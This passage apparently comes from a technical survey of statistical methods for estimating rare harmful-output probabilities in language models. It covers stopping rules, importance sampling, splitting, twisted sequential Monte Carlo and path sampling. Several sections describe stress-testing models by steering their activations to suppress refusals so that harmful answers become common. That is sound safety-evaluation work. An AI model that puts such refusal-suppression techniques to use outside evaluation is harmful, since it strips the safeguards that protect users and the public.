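A posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. If a prompt's only failure comes on its eighth and last response, the frequency estimate is 12.5%. With the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior from the previous section, the posterior mean is 6.1%, whether the evaluator had planned eight responses or stopped because of the failure. Kher and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals for adaptive sampling mainly for this reason, since standard confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. But the posterior's accuracy depends on the prior and the model. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports simulations in which a hierarchical model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80%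 of the time.

Pilditch wrote the software package optstop at the UK AI Security Institute. It stops sampling once an interval (97% by default) is narrower than a width the user chooses. In nine test settings of about 2,000 planned runs each, with the width set to 5 percentage points, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This kind of rule can stop much too early when failures are rare. With a uniform prior, 81 responses without a failure give a 97% interval narrower than 5 percentage points, but a prompt that fails once in 100 tries produces such a run 44% of the time. To guard against this, Pilditch multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so he tested this safeguard separately. With the multiplier, the rule would need about 416 responses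 without a failure before stopping. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability would then still be 0.7%, about 70 times a rate of one in 10,000.

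## Importance sampling from an altered model

An evaluator with full access to the model can alter it so that it fails often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. The methods so far rely instead on failures of the original model. This technique is called importance sampling, and the altered version is called the proposal model. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces it to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950.

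### The estimator

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal model writes it. Each is a product of token probabilities, so a computer that runs both models can calculate it exactly. The weight of a response is

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

The evaluator draws n responses from the proposal, has the judge label them, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. If the proposal is a thousand times as likely as the original model to write a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

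This estimate is unbiased. One draw contributes w(x) × h(x), where h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and its average over the proposal's responses is

sum of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) = sum of P(x) × h(x) = p.

Q(x) cancels, so the average is right for any proposal that can write every failure the original can write.

The compliance token in the earlier example has a probability of about 9 in 10,000 at temperature 1. If the model fails whenever it draws that token, and the proposal raises the token's probability to one half, each failure has a weight of 0.00091/0.5, or about 0.0018. A hundred draws will contain about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0018/100, or 0.0009, with a relative standard error of 10%. Plain sampling would need about 110,000 responses for the same precision.

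The evaluator has to calculate P(x) under the sampling settings they want the failure probability for. Weights calculated at temperature 1 give the failure probability at temperature 1, even if the product runs at 0.5.

The ideal proposal writes only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does:

Q*(x) = P(x) × h(x)/p.

Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But calculating Q* requires p, the quantity being estimated. Sampling from Q* would also require steering each response towards failure with exactly the right probabilities at every token. The evaluator could instead run the original model and keep only the failures, but at p = 10⁻⁴ each failure would take 10,000 responses on average. Practical proposals therefore only approximate Q*.

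### How many draws it takes

The precision depends on the weights of the failures that the original model would produce. If W is their average, the estimate has variance (pW − p²)/n and a relative standard error of

√((W/p − 1)/n).

For plain sampling, every weight is 1 and this formula reduces to the one in the section on counting. For the ideal proposal, W equals p and the error is zero. For other proposals, importance sampling needs about W times as many draws as plain sampling, so it saves draws only when W is below 1.

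A proposal that fails often can still be inefficient. Suppose the original model has two equally likely ways to fail, and the proposal produces one of them 49% of the time and the other 1% of the time. It fails in half of its responses, like the proposal in the first example. But the failures it rarely produces have 49 times the weight of the others, so a relative standard error of 10% takes about 2,450 draws instead of 100. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that a large expected number of failures in the proposal's sample is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate.

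A few extremely rare responses with huge weights can dominate the variance, which then overstates how many draws a usually accurate estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, instead base the number of draws on D, the average of ln(w/p) over the failures that the original model would produce. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the ideal one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If ln(w/p) varies little around its average, roughly e^D draws are necessary and sufficient. e^D is 1/p for plain sampling and 1 for the ideal proposal. With far fewer than e^D draws, the estimate will nearly always be too low.

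Beh and colleagues show that the estimate settles on the true value exactly when n is much larger than w/p for nearly all the failures that the original model produces. They also show that in a standard test problem, where a failure means that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a high threshold, the best normal proposal has an e^D of about 1.5 however rare the failure is. But even this proposal occasionally produces very large weights, so they suspect that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work.

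Evaluators often summarise the weights as an effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which ranges from 1, when one response has all the weight, to n, when all weights are equal, as *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains. The number is easy to misread when failures are rare. In the first example, about 50 of the 100 responses are safe, with weights near 2, and 50 are failures, with weights near zero. The effective sample size is 50, although the estimate of p is as precise as one from 110,000 plain responses. The formula ignores which responses are failures. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that its derivation involves too many assumptions for it to be even a reasonable approximation of what it claims to measure. It is more informative to apply it to the weights of the failures alone, though a high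 value is no guarantee there either, as a later example shows.

### A family of altered language models

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by first altering the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token, so that it refuses less often. This requires no retraining, and a strength setting controls the size of the change.

A strong alteration makes harmful answers common, but it also makes the wording less like the original model's. The weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate over a long response. If the log ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.3, the log weight has a standard deviation of 5.2 over 300 tokens. Weights then commonly vary by a factor of about 180 in either direction, compared with 2.6 over ten tokens.

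Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to bring the proposal closer to the original. One mixes the models at every token. If a is the share of the original, the software draws the next token from

(1 − a) × altered model's probabilities + a × original model's probabilities.

The other adjustment is to have the altered model write the first t tokens and the original model write the rest. After the switch, P and Q give every token the same probability, so only the first t tokens affect the weight. This can work because the opening of a response strongly affects whether the model goes on to help.

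The evaluator must then choose the strength, the share a and the switching point t. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which uses a trial sample to estimate which proposal is closest to the ideal one. For 10% of the requests, they generate trial responses, each with a randomly chosen combination of settings. The judge labels these responses, and the researchers weight each failure to correct for how it was sampled. They then calculate the weighted average of ln Q(x) over the trial failures for every candidate combination and choose the combination with the highest average.

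Maximising this average minimises an estimate of D, the exponent in Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size result. It also takes little compute, because each candidate model only scores existing text. Angell and colleagues select one combination per target model and use it for all the requests, including the 90% not used to select it.

### Accuracy and savings

The main test used the same 313 harmful requests, five open-weight models and judge as the 10,000-response counts described earlier. Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses per request from each chosen proposal. The estimates generally agreed with the counts and approached them faster than plain sampling did with the same number of responses.

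Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 plain responses contain no failure 95% of the time. In another comparison, 500 draws from the proposal gave non-zero estimates for considerably more requests than 1,000 plain responses did.

The researchers also tested the selection step by comparing 500-draw estimates from the selected proposal with estimates from proposals of various strengths. The selected proposal had the lowest mean squared error for all five models.

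The saving applies only to the number of responses in the final estimate. The evaluator also has to generate the trial responses, which are shared across all the requests, and run the original model on every response to calculate P(x).

Two further tests used harmless questions that invite sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (invented facts), with 20 questions for each trait. One sycophancy question stated that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated and asked the model to agree. One hallucination question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A response counted as a failure only if it scored at least 50 on both, which excluded garbled text from an altered model.

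Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size in these tests. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. The variance formula predicts this, because even an ideal alteration has less room to improve on plain sampling when the original model already fails often.

Outside evaluators can't use the method on most commercial models because it needs the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal distributions might require only the ability to write the start of a response and read the model's token probabilities. They also describe how to extend the estimator to conversations and to models that reason before they answer, but they tested neither extension. For a reasoning model, the importance weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge is given only the answer. The product may then run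 over thousands of tokens, which makes early switching more important.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

The estimator is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every failure, but an evaluator has only one sample. Consider a prompt with a true failure probability of 10⁻³ and two types of failure. Type A answers open with plain agreement, while type B answers open like a refusal but then give the harmful information. Altering the model to suppress refusals could make type A very common and type B rarer than before.

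| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original model | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Probability under the proposal | 0.5 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Weight | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 90 |

With 500 draws, the evaluator sees about 250 type A failures. 99.5% of such samples contain no type B failure, and they give an estimate close to 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁴/500, or 10⁻⁴, which is a tenth of the true value. The estimate's standard error appears to be 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

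About one in 200 samples contains a type B failure, which adds 90/500 to the estimate and raises it to 18%, or 180 times the true value. Over many samples, these failures contribute 0.005 × 0.18, or 9 × 10⁻⁴, to the average estimate, which is exactly the type B probability. The estimator is unbiased because these rare, large overestimates balance the underestimates from nearly all other samples.

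Plain sampling would be much better for this prompt. The original model's failures have an average weight of about 81 under the proposal, so importance sampling needs about 81 times as many draws for the same standard error. Chatterjee and Diaconis's e^D is about 24,000, but their rule assumes that ln(w/p) varies little, and here it differs greatly between the two types. Beh and colleagues' condition does not rely on that assumption, and it requires n to be much larger than 90,000, the value of w/p for type B.

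*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same thing can happen in a simple setting. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the low side. An evaluator who knows only about the high side might sample from a normal distribution centred on 4. That distribution produces a value below −3 about once in a trillion draws, so the estimate settles near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 44 times too low, and its apparent error is small.

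Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method can lead an evaluator into this situation. The method scores candidates by how probable they make the failures in the trial sample. If the trial contains no type B failures, making type B rarer does not lower a candidate's score. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests a problem with three separate failure regions. Proposals with light tails tended to miss the third region and gave biased estimates. Proposals with heavier tails, which reach unusual outcomes more often, were more likely to find it.

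A proposal can also produce many failures of the wrong kind. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car that has to brake when the vehicle ahead stops. The car crashes only if its obstacle detector misses the vehicle many times in a row. One proposal gave the detector a 50% chance of missing at every moment, even when a miss was harmless. A trained proposal raised the chance of a miss mainly at the distances where misses matter.

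| Proposal | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses half the time, 100 runs | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Misses half the time, 1,000 runs | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Trained, 100 runs | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The proposal with the most crashes per run gave by far the lowest estimates, because its crashes included many needless misses that the real detector would almost never make. Because 10,000 ordinary runs produced no crash, the true probability is unknown, and the trained proposal's estimate could also be too low.

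Changing the definition of failure can create the same problem. An evaluator who adopts a stricter rule can relabel the old responses, but the proposal may rarely produce the responses that newly count as failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer methods that sample only from the original model.

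Large overestimates are less likely. An estimate that is never negative and is right on average exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95% lower bound on p, however poor the proposal. A safety claim requires an upper bound, and to get one, the evaluator has to limit the weights.

### Limiting the weights

Hesterberg's safeguard, the defensive mixture, draws some complete responses from the original model. Before each response, the software chooses the original with probability a and the altered model otherwise. The combined proposal writes response x with probability

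M(x) = a × P(x) + (1 − a) × Q(x).

M(x) is at least a × P(x), so the weight P(x)/M(x) can't exceed 1/a. The evaluator applies this weight to every response, whichever model produced it. The variance is then never much more than 1/a times that of plain sampling with the same number of draws. Hesterberg generally sets a between 0.1 and 0.5. He also recommends fixing the number of responses from each model in advance, for example exactly 100 original responses out of 500 when a is 0.2, because this is more accurate than choosing the model at random for each draw.

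Mixing at every token gives a much weaker guarantee. Each token's probability under the mixture is at least a times its probability under the original model. Over T tokens, the probability of the whole response is at least a^T × P(x), so the weight can be as large as a^(−T). Innes and Ramamoorthy make the same point about driving simulations, where a limit on the ratio at each step does not limit the product over a long sequence.

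| Share a of the original model | Cap, whole responses | Cap, token by token, 10 tokens | Cap, token by token, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5 × 10¹³ |

These caps are worst cases. If the two models disagree strongly on only three tokens of a response and agree on the rest, the weight is at most about a⁻³. Switching after t tokens lowers the cap to a^(−t), so Angell and colleagues' combination of token mixing and switching can keep the weights moderate if the switch comes early. But neither token mixing nor switching gives the fixed cap of 1/a that including complete responses from the original model does.

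In the example with two types of failure, a share of 0.2 raises the probability of type B from 1 in 100,000 draws to about 1 in 5,300 and lowers its weight from 90 to 4.8. The estimate then needs about 4.3 times as many draws as plain sampling, down from 81 times. If a type B failure appears among 500 draws, the estimate is about ten times too high instead of 180 times. But 91% of 500-draw samples still contain no type B failure and still give an estimate of 10⁻⁴. The cap reduces the errors in a large sample, but a small sample will probably still miss a failure that neither model is likely to write.

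The responses drawn from the original model do provide a valid upper bound. If none of the 100 original responses fails, the ordinary counting bound of 2.95% applies, and lowering it to 10⁻⁴ still takes nearly 30,000 original responses with no failures. Importance sampling can therefore use very few responses to measure failures that the proposal covers, but ruling out other kinds of failure takes as many responses as before.

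When the evaluator knows of several ways a failure can happen, the proposal can include a component for each. Hesterberg estimated the roughly 0.3% risk that an electric utility would run out of oil during a three-month winter. Bad conditions in any one month, or in several months together, could cause a shortage. Sampling from a mixture of the original distribution and one altered version was about 12 times as efficient as plain simulation. With seven altered versions, one for each combination of months, it was about 55 times as efficient. A language-model evaluator could similarly combine alterations that lead to different styles of harmful answer.

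### Which checks can reveal a missed failure

The usual diagnostics depend on the weights in the sample. The table shows typical values of these diagnostics for the example without the safeguard, when 500 draws contain no type B failure.

| Check | Result | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the sample | About 250 | Plenty |
| Relative standard error | 4.5% | Precise |
| Effective sample size, all responses | About 250 of 500 | Good |
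| Effective sample size, failures only | About 250 of 250 | Perfect |
| Average weight of all responses, which should be near 1 | 1.00, give or take 0.04 | Correct |
| Largest weight's share of the total | 0.4% | Small |

All six checks look fine even though the estimate is ten times too low. The average weight is the closest to a real test, because its expected value is 1 only if the responses missing from the proposal's sample are included. But the missing type B responses contribute only 0.0009 of that total. The evaluator would need about five million draws to distinguish a gap that small from chance, and a sample that large would contain about 50 type B failures anyway.

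Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below that tolerance. The same sample size works for every problem, including those that need far more draws. It is astronomically large in their proof, so the result shows a flaw in principle but does not give a practical threshold. They propose instead checking that the largest weight's share of the total is below a limit such as 1%. They also give a counterexample to this check, in which one rarely sampled outcome has half of the probability under the original distribution and the check passes long before that outcome appears.

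*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) uses the shape of the largest observed weights to estimate how heavy the tail is. If the estimated tail index, k̂, is above 0.5, the ordinary effective sample size is highly unreliable. Such checks are good at detecting a proposal whose failures have very uneven weights, which is a common problem with long responses. They can't detect type B in the example, because every observed failure has the same small weight. Hesterberg notes the same limitation in his oil model, where the observed weights may show no sign of a problem if no draw comes from the neglected part of the failure region.

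Repeating the procedure with new random draws doesn't help much either, since 99.5% of the repetitions will miss type B and give similar estimates. A much larger sample sometimes helps. In the braking simulation, ten times as many runs raised the estimate by a factor of about 18,000, a clear sign that the first estimate had not converged.

The most direct check uses failures from another source. If the original model produces a type B answer, the evaluator can calculate its probability under both models and will find a weight of around 90. Any weight above 1 means that the proposal produces that answer less often than the original model does. One such failure reveals the gap, and about 3,300 responses from the original model have a 95% chance of containing one. Failures reported by users or collected in earlier tests can also be used, with almost no extra work, if the evaluator has the exact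 prompt and response. A second proposal, altered in a different way, may also reveal a gap if its estimate is much higher, though both proposals can miss the same failures.

Angell and colleagues made this kind of direct check when they compared their results with 10,000 plain responses. A type of failure with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁴ would appear about nine times among those responses, so the general agreement is good evidence that their proposals didn't miss failures that common, but little evidence about much rarer ones. For one request, their estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². If the model also had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer that the proposal hardly ever produces, that estimate would be 200,000 times too low, and 10,000 plain responses would have only a 1% chance of including such an answer.

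## Splitting partially generated responses

Importance sampling alters the model to make failures common, whereas splitting keeps the original model and changes how the evaluator allocates the sampling budget. The evaluator pauses responses partway, copies the ones that look likely to fail, and divides each one's probability among its copies.

### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Suppose one in ten responses to a dangerous request opens without a refusal. One in ten of those reaches the forbidden topic, one in ten of those begins to describe a method, and one in ten of those gives usable instructions. The failure probability is 0.1⁴, or 10⁻⁴, but each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample.

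If the evaluator runs 1,000 continuations at each stage, starting from responses that passed the previous one, the relative standard error is 9.5% for each factor and 19% for their product. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 complete responses for the same precision. The 19% figure assumes the best case, in which every response that passes a stage has the same chance of passing the next.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, a general version of splitting that sets each threshold from the scores of the current sample. The paper applies it to a model's internal activations, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a similar scheme to prompts and responses together. For a single prompt, the natural stages are points within the response.

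### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues adapt Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. The evaluator starts N responses, each with a weight of 1/N. The original model extends each response by a fixed number of tokens. The software then sorts the partial responses into groups whose members should have similar chances of failing. From each group, it draws about the same number of copies at random in proportion to weight, and divides the group's total weight equally among them. The cycle repeats until the responses are complete, and the estimated failure probability is the total weight of the responses that fail.

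Here is one cycle with 100 partial responses, of which five look promising, meaning likely to fail.

| | Promising | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Partial responses | 5 | 95 |
| Weight of each | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total weight of the group | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Copies after resampling | 50 | 50 |
| Weight of each copy | 0.001 | 0.019 |

If four of the 50 promising copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 4 × 0.001, or 0.004. At that failure probability, 100 plain responses would include no failures 67% of the time.

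These four failures are weaker evidence than four independent ones, because the 50 copies come from at most five openings and all four failures may share the same opening. The binomial intervals from the section on counting therefore don't apply, and neither does the rule of three when a run produces no failures. To measure the uncertainty, the evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure and see how much the estimates vary.

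### Why the grouping affects only the variance

Every partial response has some true chance of ending in failure if the original model completes it. The sum of these chances, each multiplied by its response's weight, is exactly p before any text exists. Once the responses are complete, each chance is 1 or 0, so the sum is the estimate.

Extending the partial responses and resampling them both leave the sum unchanged on average. A partial response's chance of failing is the average of the chances of its possible extensions. When a group with total weight W is resampled into n copies, a response with weight w gets n × w/W copies on average, each with weight W/n, so its expected total weight is still w. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of responses and any grouping, even a random one. Liu and colleagues' proof requires only that every occupied group keeps at least one copy and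 that the grouping uses no information from later in the run.

The grouping does affect the variance. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that the variance is approximately σ²/N, where each checkpoint adds to σ² the sum over groups of

(π²/a) × (U + V).

Here π is the probability that a plain response would be in the group at that point, and a is the group's share of the copies. V measures how much the members' chances of failing differ, and U measures how much those chances typically change before the next checkpoint. Another term covers the first stretch of text. The best groups contain responses with nearly equal chances of failing, and the evaluator doesn't need to know what those chances are.

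In the example, suppose the promising 5% of partial responses each have an 8% chance of failing and the rest have none. Splitting then needs about a sixth as many responses as plain sampling. If the evaluator instead assigns 5% of the partial responses to one group at random and the rest to the other, splitting needs about 1.9 times as many responses as plain sampling, because half of the copies now have most of the probability. These losses accumulate when there are many checkpoints.

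### Results on toxic stories and harmful requests

Liu and colleagues' first test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. One prompt described a girl who finds a huge cabinet in her living room. A continuation counted as a failure if a classifier scored it as highly toxic. A reference sample of 1,048,576 plain continuations contained 13 failures, which gives a failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method then had 40 runs of 14,336 continuations each.

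Liu and colleagues compared several ways of grouping partial responses. The simplest used the toxicity score of the text so far. The hybrid versions first clustered the responses by the model's hidden states (its internal activations at a chosen layer), then switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. The last column gives the number of continuations plain sampling needs divided by the number the method needs, so values below 1 mean the method does worse. They report this gain only for Weighted Ensemble. The other two values come from applying the same formula to the reported spreads.

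| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, weakest hybrid shown | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best hybrid shown | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
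| Angell and colleagues' altered model | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |

The toxicity score did badly on its own because it measures what a text already contains, and the first few words of a story that will turn toxic usually look harmless. Hidden states seem to contain some information about what will come later in the text.

The best gain is modest. Even with the best hybrid, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.6 times the average estimate, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of several. This spread is known only roughly because it was measured from forty runs. The evaluator would also need to know in advance which layer to use. The reference value has a relative standard error of 28%, which is too large to tell whether an average estimate is accurate to within a few per cent.

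The second test used Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests. There were five runs of 1,024 responses each, and the reference rate came from 10,000 responses. The last column gives the standard error of a plain sample of 1,024 responses, calculated from the reference rate.

| Category | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' altered model | Weighted Ensemble, hybrid | Plain sampling, standard error |
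|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0.16 |

Weighted Ensemble came closest to the reference in all three categories. But in the two categories where failures were more common, its estimates varied at least as much as plain sampling would have. Only the category with the rarest failures suggests an advantage, and that result comes from just five runs. The results show that the method works on a modern safety-trained model, but they don't clearly show that it is more efficient than plain sampling, and none of the failure probabilities was near 10⁻⁵.

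Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling, which causes problems for methods aimed at one kind of failure. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and recalculated each method's estimate from its old samples. A hybrid Weighted Ensemble gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴, while the altered model and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

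### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo replaces the groups with a learned forecast. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) brought such forecasts to language models by training a "twist function" to estimate how likely a partial response is to end in failure. The ideal twist function equals the true chance of failure from that point under the original model, or any fixed multiple of it.

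At each checkpoint, the software weights every partial response by its new forecast divided by its previous one, then draws copies in proportion to these weights. At the last step, a failure gets a weight of 1 divided by its latest forecast, and a safe response gets zero. The estimate is the product of the average weights at each step.

With one checkpoint and a starting forecast of 1, suppose five of 100 partial responses have a forecast of 0.08 and the other 95 have a forecast of 0.0001. The average weight is 0.0041. About 98 of the 100 copies will come from the five responses with the higher forecast. If eight of these copies fail and none of the others do, the average final weight is (8/0.08)/100, or 1. The estimate is 0.0041 × 1, or 0.0041.

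Errors in the forecast largely cancel. If the forecast for the promising responses were 0.16, twice the correct value, the first average would be 0.0081 and the second 0.5, so the estimate would barely change. Zhao and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of twist. *Foresight* (2026), which studies rare events in random processes, notes that using a classifier's forecast directly as the probability estimate provides no error bar and gives a biased answer if the classifier is miscalibrated. Using the same classifier as a twist keeps the estimate unbiased and provides an error bar.

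A poor forecast can still make the variance very large. If one of the responses with a forecast of 0.0001 survives resampling and fails, its final weight is 10,000 and it adds 0.41 to the estimate. In the Weighted Ensemble example, where half of the copies stayed with the unpromising group, the same failure would add only 0.019.

Zhao and colleagues also use the twist when sampling tokens, multiplying each token's probability by the forecast for the text it would produce. This makes the method a form of importance sampling. They tested it on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, where plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of responses to find one failure. Resampling with the learned twist gave accurate estimates when they ran enough responses in parallel. Also using the twist to sample tokens reduced the number of responses needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made little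 difference.

The same paper gives a way to check the estimate when the evaluator has one real failure from the original model. In an ordinary run, the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. If the evaluator inserts the real failure into the run and keeps at least one copy through every resampling, the logarithm is too high on average. When the two averages are close, the estimate is probably accurate. A large gap can mean that the twist gives too little weight to that kind of failure.

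Training the twist is the main difficulty. Zhao and colleagues' procedure contrasts responses that fail with ones drawn using the current twist, so it needs examples of failure. When Zhao and colleagues had no examples, they used weighted samples from the method itself. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that finding examples can itself be a rare-event problem. Kim, Nam and colleagues found in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) that training becomes hard when the original model rarely produces the target outputs, because few samples provide any training signal. They therefore retrain the model repeatedly on its own guided outputs, so that the targets become more common.

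An adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo was released in August 2026 by four of the Weighted Ensemble paper's five authors. The comparisons above use Zhao and colleagues' original method, so they may understate what the approach can now do.

### Path sampling

Path sampling starts from a complete response and repeatedly rewrites its ending. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted it from computational chemistry. At each step, the software cuts the response at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. If the new version scores higher on the property of interest, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower, it replaces the old one with probability

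e^(−b × drop in score),

where b sets how strongly the process favours high scores. With b = 0.1, a version that scores five points lower is accepted 61% of the time. After many steps, responses appear in proportion to P(x) × e^(b × score), so high scores are overrepresented by a known factor, apart from one unknown constant.

The researchers run this process at several strengths. They estimate the constants jointly by requiring the samples from different strengths to agree where their scores overlap, then reweight all the samples to match the original model's distribution. The weights depend only on the scores, so the calculation doesn't need token probabilities.

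Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, an even smaller story model, with a prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest. Their rare event was hard-to-read text, measured by an index that rises with word and sentence length and reaches 14 for university-level text. Using about 400 million tokens each, path sampling could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could, with narrower intervals for rare scores. For some of the rarest scores, however, doubling the number of steps changed the estimate by nearly its full size, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

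The samples also showed that, in the failures, the model had got stuck repeating "ru" from a character's name rather than producing sophisticated prose. The index counted the repetition as an extremely long word. An evaluator who looked only at the probability could easily have misunderstood the risk.

The process can get stuck on such a text because almost every rewrite scores much lower. It also rarely changes the opening. In a 300-token response, a random cut falls within the first ten tokens only about once in 30 steps, and a cut that early discards nearly all the text that produced the high score. This is a serious weakness for harmful requests, where the opening often determines whether the model refuses.

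Yang and colleagues tested path sampling on events whose probabilities they could establish independently. Path sampling found no instances of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, while their own method, which searches for an altered model to use as the proposal, produced estimates for events as rare as 10⁻⁹. The usual convergence check, which compares several independent runs, may not reveal that path sampling missed these events, for the same reason that repeating importance sampling may not reveal such a failure.

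### Requirements

| | Weighted Ensemble | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Path sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of guidance | Hidden states, a graded score or both | A learned forecast | A graded score for complete responses |
| Training | None | Yes, with real or approximate examples of failure | None |
| Access to partial responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model's internals | For hidden states | For changing the token draws | None |

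Dorman and colleagues note that path sampling needs only completions, so outside researchers could use it through a standard interface. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that outsiders could group partial responses by score or with a separate text-embedding model. Both approaches require an interface that lets the evaluator submit the start of a response for the model to continue. None of the three methods works with a chat service that always begins a fresh reply.

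Path sampling needs more than a yes-or-no judge. If almost every response scores 0, path sampling accepts almost every rewrite and searches no better than plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues suggest guiding the search with a graded score instead, such as the number of words associated with unsafe text. The final estimate can still use the yes-or-no rule, but the graded score has to rise as responses get closer to real failures.

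### Failures without early signs

Splitting would ideally be guided by each partial response's true chance of failing, but Yang and colleagues explain why an evaluator can't simply calculate it. Before the first token, that chance is p, so calculating it would solve the original problem. After that, calculating it requires summing over every possible continuation, and even the small model GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts.

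Sometimes even a perfect guide would not help. Suppose a model gives correct medical advice but has a one-in-10,000 chance of writing the wrong dose in its last sentence, whatever came before. Until that sentence, every partial response has the same chance of failing, so copying some of them only adds noise.

A failure decided by the first token causes the same difficulty. In the earlier example, a compliant opening had a probability of about 9 in 10,000, so a set of 100 partial responses will contain one only about 9% of the time, the same as for 100 complete responses. When no compliant opening appears, splitting doesn't help, because it can only copy openings that were sampled.

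Splitting works best when a response moves towards failure in several moderately unlikely steps, each of which the evaluator can detect. If a single unlikely draw decides the outcome, importance sampling is better because it can raise the probability of that draw directly.

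## Extrapolating to rarer failures and untested prompts

Importance sampling and splitting give estimates that are right on average, though a single estimate can be far off. An extrapolated estimate may not be right even on average, because the evaluator measures failures where they are common, fits a trend, and assumes that it continues to a model or a set of prompts where failures are too rare to measure.

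### Blending the model with a less safe variant

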